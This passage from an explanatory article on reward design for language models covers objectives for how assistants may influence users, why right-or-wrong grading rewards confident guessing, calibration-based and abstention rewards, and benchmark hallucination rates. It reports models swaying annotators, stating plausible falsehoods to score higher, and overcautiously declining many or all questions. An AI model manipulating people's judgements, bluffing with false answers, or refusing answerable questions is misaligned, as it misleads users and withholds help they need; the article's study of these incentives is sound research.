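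Standard RLHF is closest to myopic reward if each reply counts as one step. Carroll and colleagues add that if each token counts as a step, RLHF looks more like final reward, because annotators judge a reply after reading all of it, when the text may have already swayed them.

Counting a person's original wishes can also fail to protect that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Under initial reward, an assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there.

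No formula that uses only the ratings can settle these cases. Carroll and colleagues pair Bob's example with another that has exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she is glad of the nudges once she has exercised. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, yet any objective computed only from the ratings must treat them alike. To treat them differently, a developer has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

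Carroll and colleagues say they "mostly ignored tractability issues", but they expect existing methods to handle most of the eight objectives easily. They think final reward and ParetoUD are probably the hardest to optimize. Getting the data is the larger practical obstacle, because their analysis assumes the developer already knows how each version of a person would judge every action and how actions turn one version into another. They sketch a way to learn this by collecting judgements from many people in different states of mind and tracking how those states change. This would require far more work from annotators than choosing between two replies.

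## Right-or-wrong grading and the incentive to guess

A program can grade some replies without a human judge or a simulated user, by comparing the answer to a maths problem with a reference answer or by running code against tests. Developers usually give such a reply a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard reward for training reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and calls it "simple and effective" for improving accuracy. Most benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, award marks the same way.

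A program can grade millions of answers as right or wrong with very little computation, and nobody has to decide how bad each mistake is. Reinforcement learning can also use the count of correct answers directly, without the smooth surrogates that classifiers need, because it only needs to compare the scores of the model's own replies.

Right-or-wrong grading gives a confident error the same score as "I don't know", so it can hide differences in how often models make false claims. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8 per cent of the subjects correctly, so right-or-wrong grading scores them equally. But Gemma described another 58.7 per cent falsely, while Llama described 30 per cent falsely and declined to answer the rest.

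### When a guess pays

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing an answer correctly. Under right-or-wrong grading, guessing scores 0.2 on average and abstaining scores 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average, and the model should abstain.

More generally, let p be the chance of being right and k the penalty for an error. Answering earns p − (1 − p)k on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, a designer sets t = k/(1 + k) and solves for the penalty:

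k = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score at 20% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

Right-or-wrong grading, shown in the first row, has no penalty for wrong answers, which amounts to choosing a threshold of zero. That threshold suits someone brainstorming café names, but it is unsuitable for a nurse checking a dose.

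Right-or-wrong grading directly rewards guessing during training. Under GRPO, if one of 16 replies to a question is a correct guess, training makes that guess more likely and discourages an honest "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer.

### The argument about benchmarks

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this incentive to explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

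Kalai and colleagues trace these errors to pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has not learned. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

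Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best reply. Whatever the model believes, some answer has at least a small chance of being right, while abstaining always scores zero.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and even there an admission of ignorance might score below a reply containing falsehoods. They doubt that additional hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. They propose adding penalties to the main benchmarks instead, as some Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have done. (They give the penalty for a 75 per cent threshold as 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

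They also want each question to state its threshold, so that a single model can adjust and do best under every penalty. When the penalty is unstated, a cautious model does best under some penalties and a bold one under others.

Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns which behaviour earns the highest score. They did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether the models' behaviour changed. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts their diagnosis but points out that reforming a benchmark changes training only where the benchmark is also used as training data. Elsewhere, the reform would have to work indirectly, for instance by influencing which version of a model a company releases.

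Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect an error's likely harm, which depends on the application and the user, but they consider such a penalty impractical. They also concede that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are too few categories. In the earlier example of the tenant with a broken boiler, the most useful reply was a question, which fits none of the three.

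A model can also be too cautious. On *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions. A user with no other source of information may prefer an uncertain answer to none, as long as the model makes the uncertainty clear.

### Adding a calibration score

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that a model gains by making its doubt clear. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

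c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score, a squared error that weather forecasters have used since 1950. Like the logistic loss, it is proper, which means that reporting honest probabilities minimizes it on average.

One might worry that a model could improve its calibration score by giving answers it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. The algebra shows that this doesn't pay. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its average reward is

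p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The part in brackets is smallest when q = p, where it equals p(1 − p). The average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, from 0 for a deliberately wrong answer, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

The guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if the model states 20 per cent confidence, and −0.45 if it states 90 per cent. The model therefore still gains slightly by guessing, but only if it states its confidence honestly. Software can then hide any answer below whatever confidence threshold suits the user. A nurse and a person naming a café could use the same model with different thresholds, and its developers would not have to settle on one penalty during training.

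Another proper score, the logarithmic score, also favours true probabilities, but it would not work in place of the Brier score because it penalises uncertain answers much more heavily. An answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0, so a model would do better to give one whenever its best answer had less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right.

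### What the calibration score changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with each reward on mathematics and on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of these questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

The table shows accuracy, with calibration error in brackets. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right, after sorting its answers into ten bands of confidence.

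| Test | Original model | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.7% (53) | 63.0% (37) | 62.1% (3) |
| Six other tests, after HotpotQA training | 53.3% (40) | 53.9% (46) | 56.2% (21) |
| Mathematics | 56.1% (39) | 72.9% (26) | 72.7% (10) |
| Five other tests, after maths training | 47.8% (45) | 52.5% (49) | 50.9% (25) |

On HotpotQA, the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards answered 37 per cent of questions wrongly and had a calibration error of 37 points, the same error it would have had if it had claimed complete certainty every time. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

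Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. Their figures support this on unfamiliar tests, where calibration error rose from 40 to 46 points and from 45 to 49. On the training tasks the error fell, probably because the model's confidence stayed the same while its accuracy rose. The calibration score reduced the error on both the training tasks and the unfamiliar tests, but the average gap on unfamiliar tests was still large, at 21 or 25 points.

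The improvement came mainly from the reward rather than from asking the model to think about its doubts. When the researchers told the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the calibration score had an error of 9 points without this analysis, using 113 tokens per answer compared with 92 for the ordinary model. With the analysis, its error was 3 points and it used 249 tokens per answer.

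A second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right did almost as well on the training tasks, with errors of 7 points on HotpotQA and 10 in mathematics. Developers can therefore keep the right-or-wrong reward and still get useful confidence estimates, but they must train and run another large model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the new reward as a drop-in replacement for the old one. A drop-in replacement is easier for other developers to adopt, but the guide's description is not evidence that any company has used the new reward in a released model.

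### Rewarding "I don't know" directly

Other researchers reward abstention more than a wrong answer but less than a right one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate abstention rewards can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

*KARL* (2026) found a harsher trade-off. Training on right-or-wrong rewards gave high accuracy but eliminated abstention. A simple three-way reward made models abstain more but left them less accurate than before training. In some runs, the model soon declined every question.

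If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and an untrained model answers 40 per cent of questions correctly, answering everything earns −1.4 on average. The model can quickly improve its score by declining every question, but then it can't learn which answers are right. Right-or-wrong rewards avoid this problem because they always give the model a reason to try. This is a good argument for using them early in training, even if the finished model should be more cautious. *KARL* describes its method, which adapts the reward to what the model knows, as improving accuracy about as fast as right-or-wrong rewards while preserving much more abstention.

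### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalizes errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answered without web access, under instructions that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model graded the replies.

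A correct answer adds 1 point, an incorrect one subtracts 1, and a partly correct answer or an abstention scores 0. The total is scaled to lie between −100 and 100. By the formula above, a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile at more than 50 per cent confidence. But the instructions did not state the penalty, so a model had to choose whether to answer without being given this threshold.

The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Both used a revised set of questions.

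| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

A wrong answer is not always a guess, because a model may be confidently mistaken. A low rate also does not prove that a model knows much. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate on the earlier questions, 1 per cent. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0 and a total score of 0, and that score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Leading models now score far above zero, so declining everything is no longer a good strategy.

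The choice of penalty can change which model looks better. On the earlier questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 50 per cent and a hallucination rate of 15 per cent for Argon, compared with 63 and 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The last row of the next table applies a larger penalty to the same answers.

| Penalty for an error | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
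|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 63 |
| 1 | 42 | 43 |
| 3 | about 27 | about 5 |

GPT-6 Astra might have declined to answer more often if the instructions had stated a penalty of 3, so the last row fairly compares these answers but not necessarily the two models' abilities.

The difference may arise because Google penalised errors in training and OpenAI did not, but the companies don't disclose enough about their training to establish this. It could also come from the examples each model was trained to imitate, from human ratings that favour confident replies, or from how well each model can predict whether its answer is correct. Rates also vary within one company. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's rate fell from 92 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, without any loss of accuracy. Something in OpenAI's development greatly reduced wrong answers, but the scores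 don't show what it was.

### Why right-or-wrong grading persists

Saving computation is a poor explanation for keeping right-or-wrong grading. Once a program has marked an answer right or wrong, subtracting a penalty or a squared error takes almost no further computation, and the calibration score needs no new data. Recognizing an abstention in free text can require a language model, but a benchmark can avoid that by offering "I don't know" as a fixed option.

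Habit and comparison between models are more plausible reasons. Once a benchmark introduces a penalty, researchers can no longer compare its new scores with years of old ones. A company whose model declines doubtful questions also looks worse on leaderboards that count only correct answers, as the first row of the table shows for Argon. Benchmark designers can publish a plain accuracy figure without defending a particular penalty, even though a penalty of zero is no more neutral than any other.

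Leaderboards can change this incentive by changing how they weight their scores. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on its knowledge test a weight of 10 per cent in its main index and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5 per cent. If the hallucination component is 100 minus the hallucination rate, Argon's lower accuracy on the earlier questions would lower its index score by 1.3 points relative to GPT-6 Astra, and its lower hallucination rate would raise it by 1.8. If accuracy had the full 15 per cent, Argon would instead lose about 2 points.
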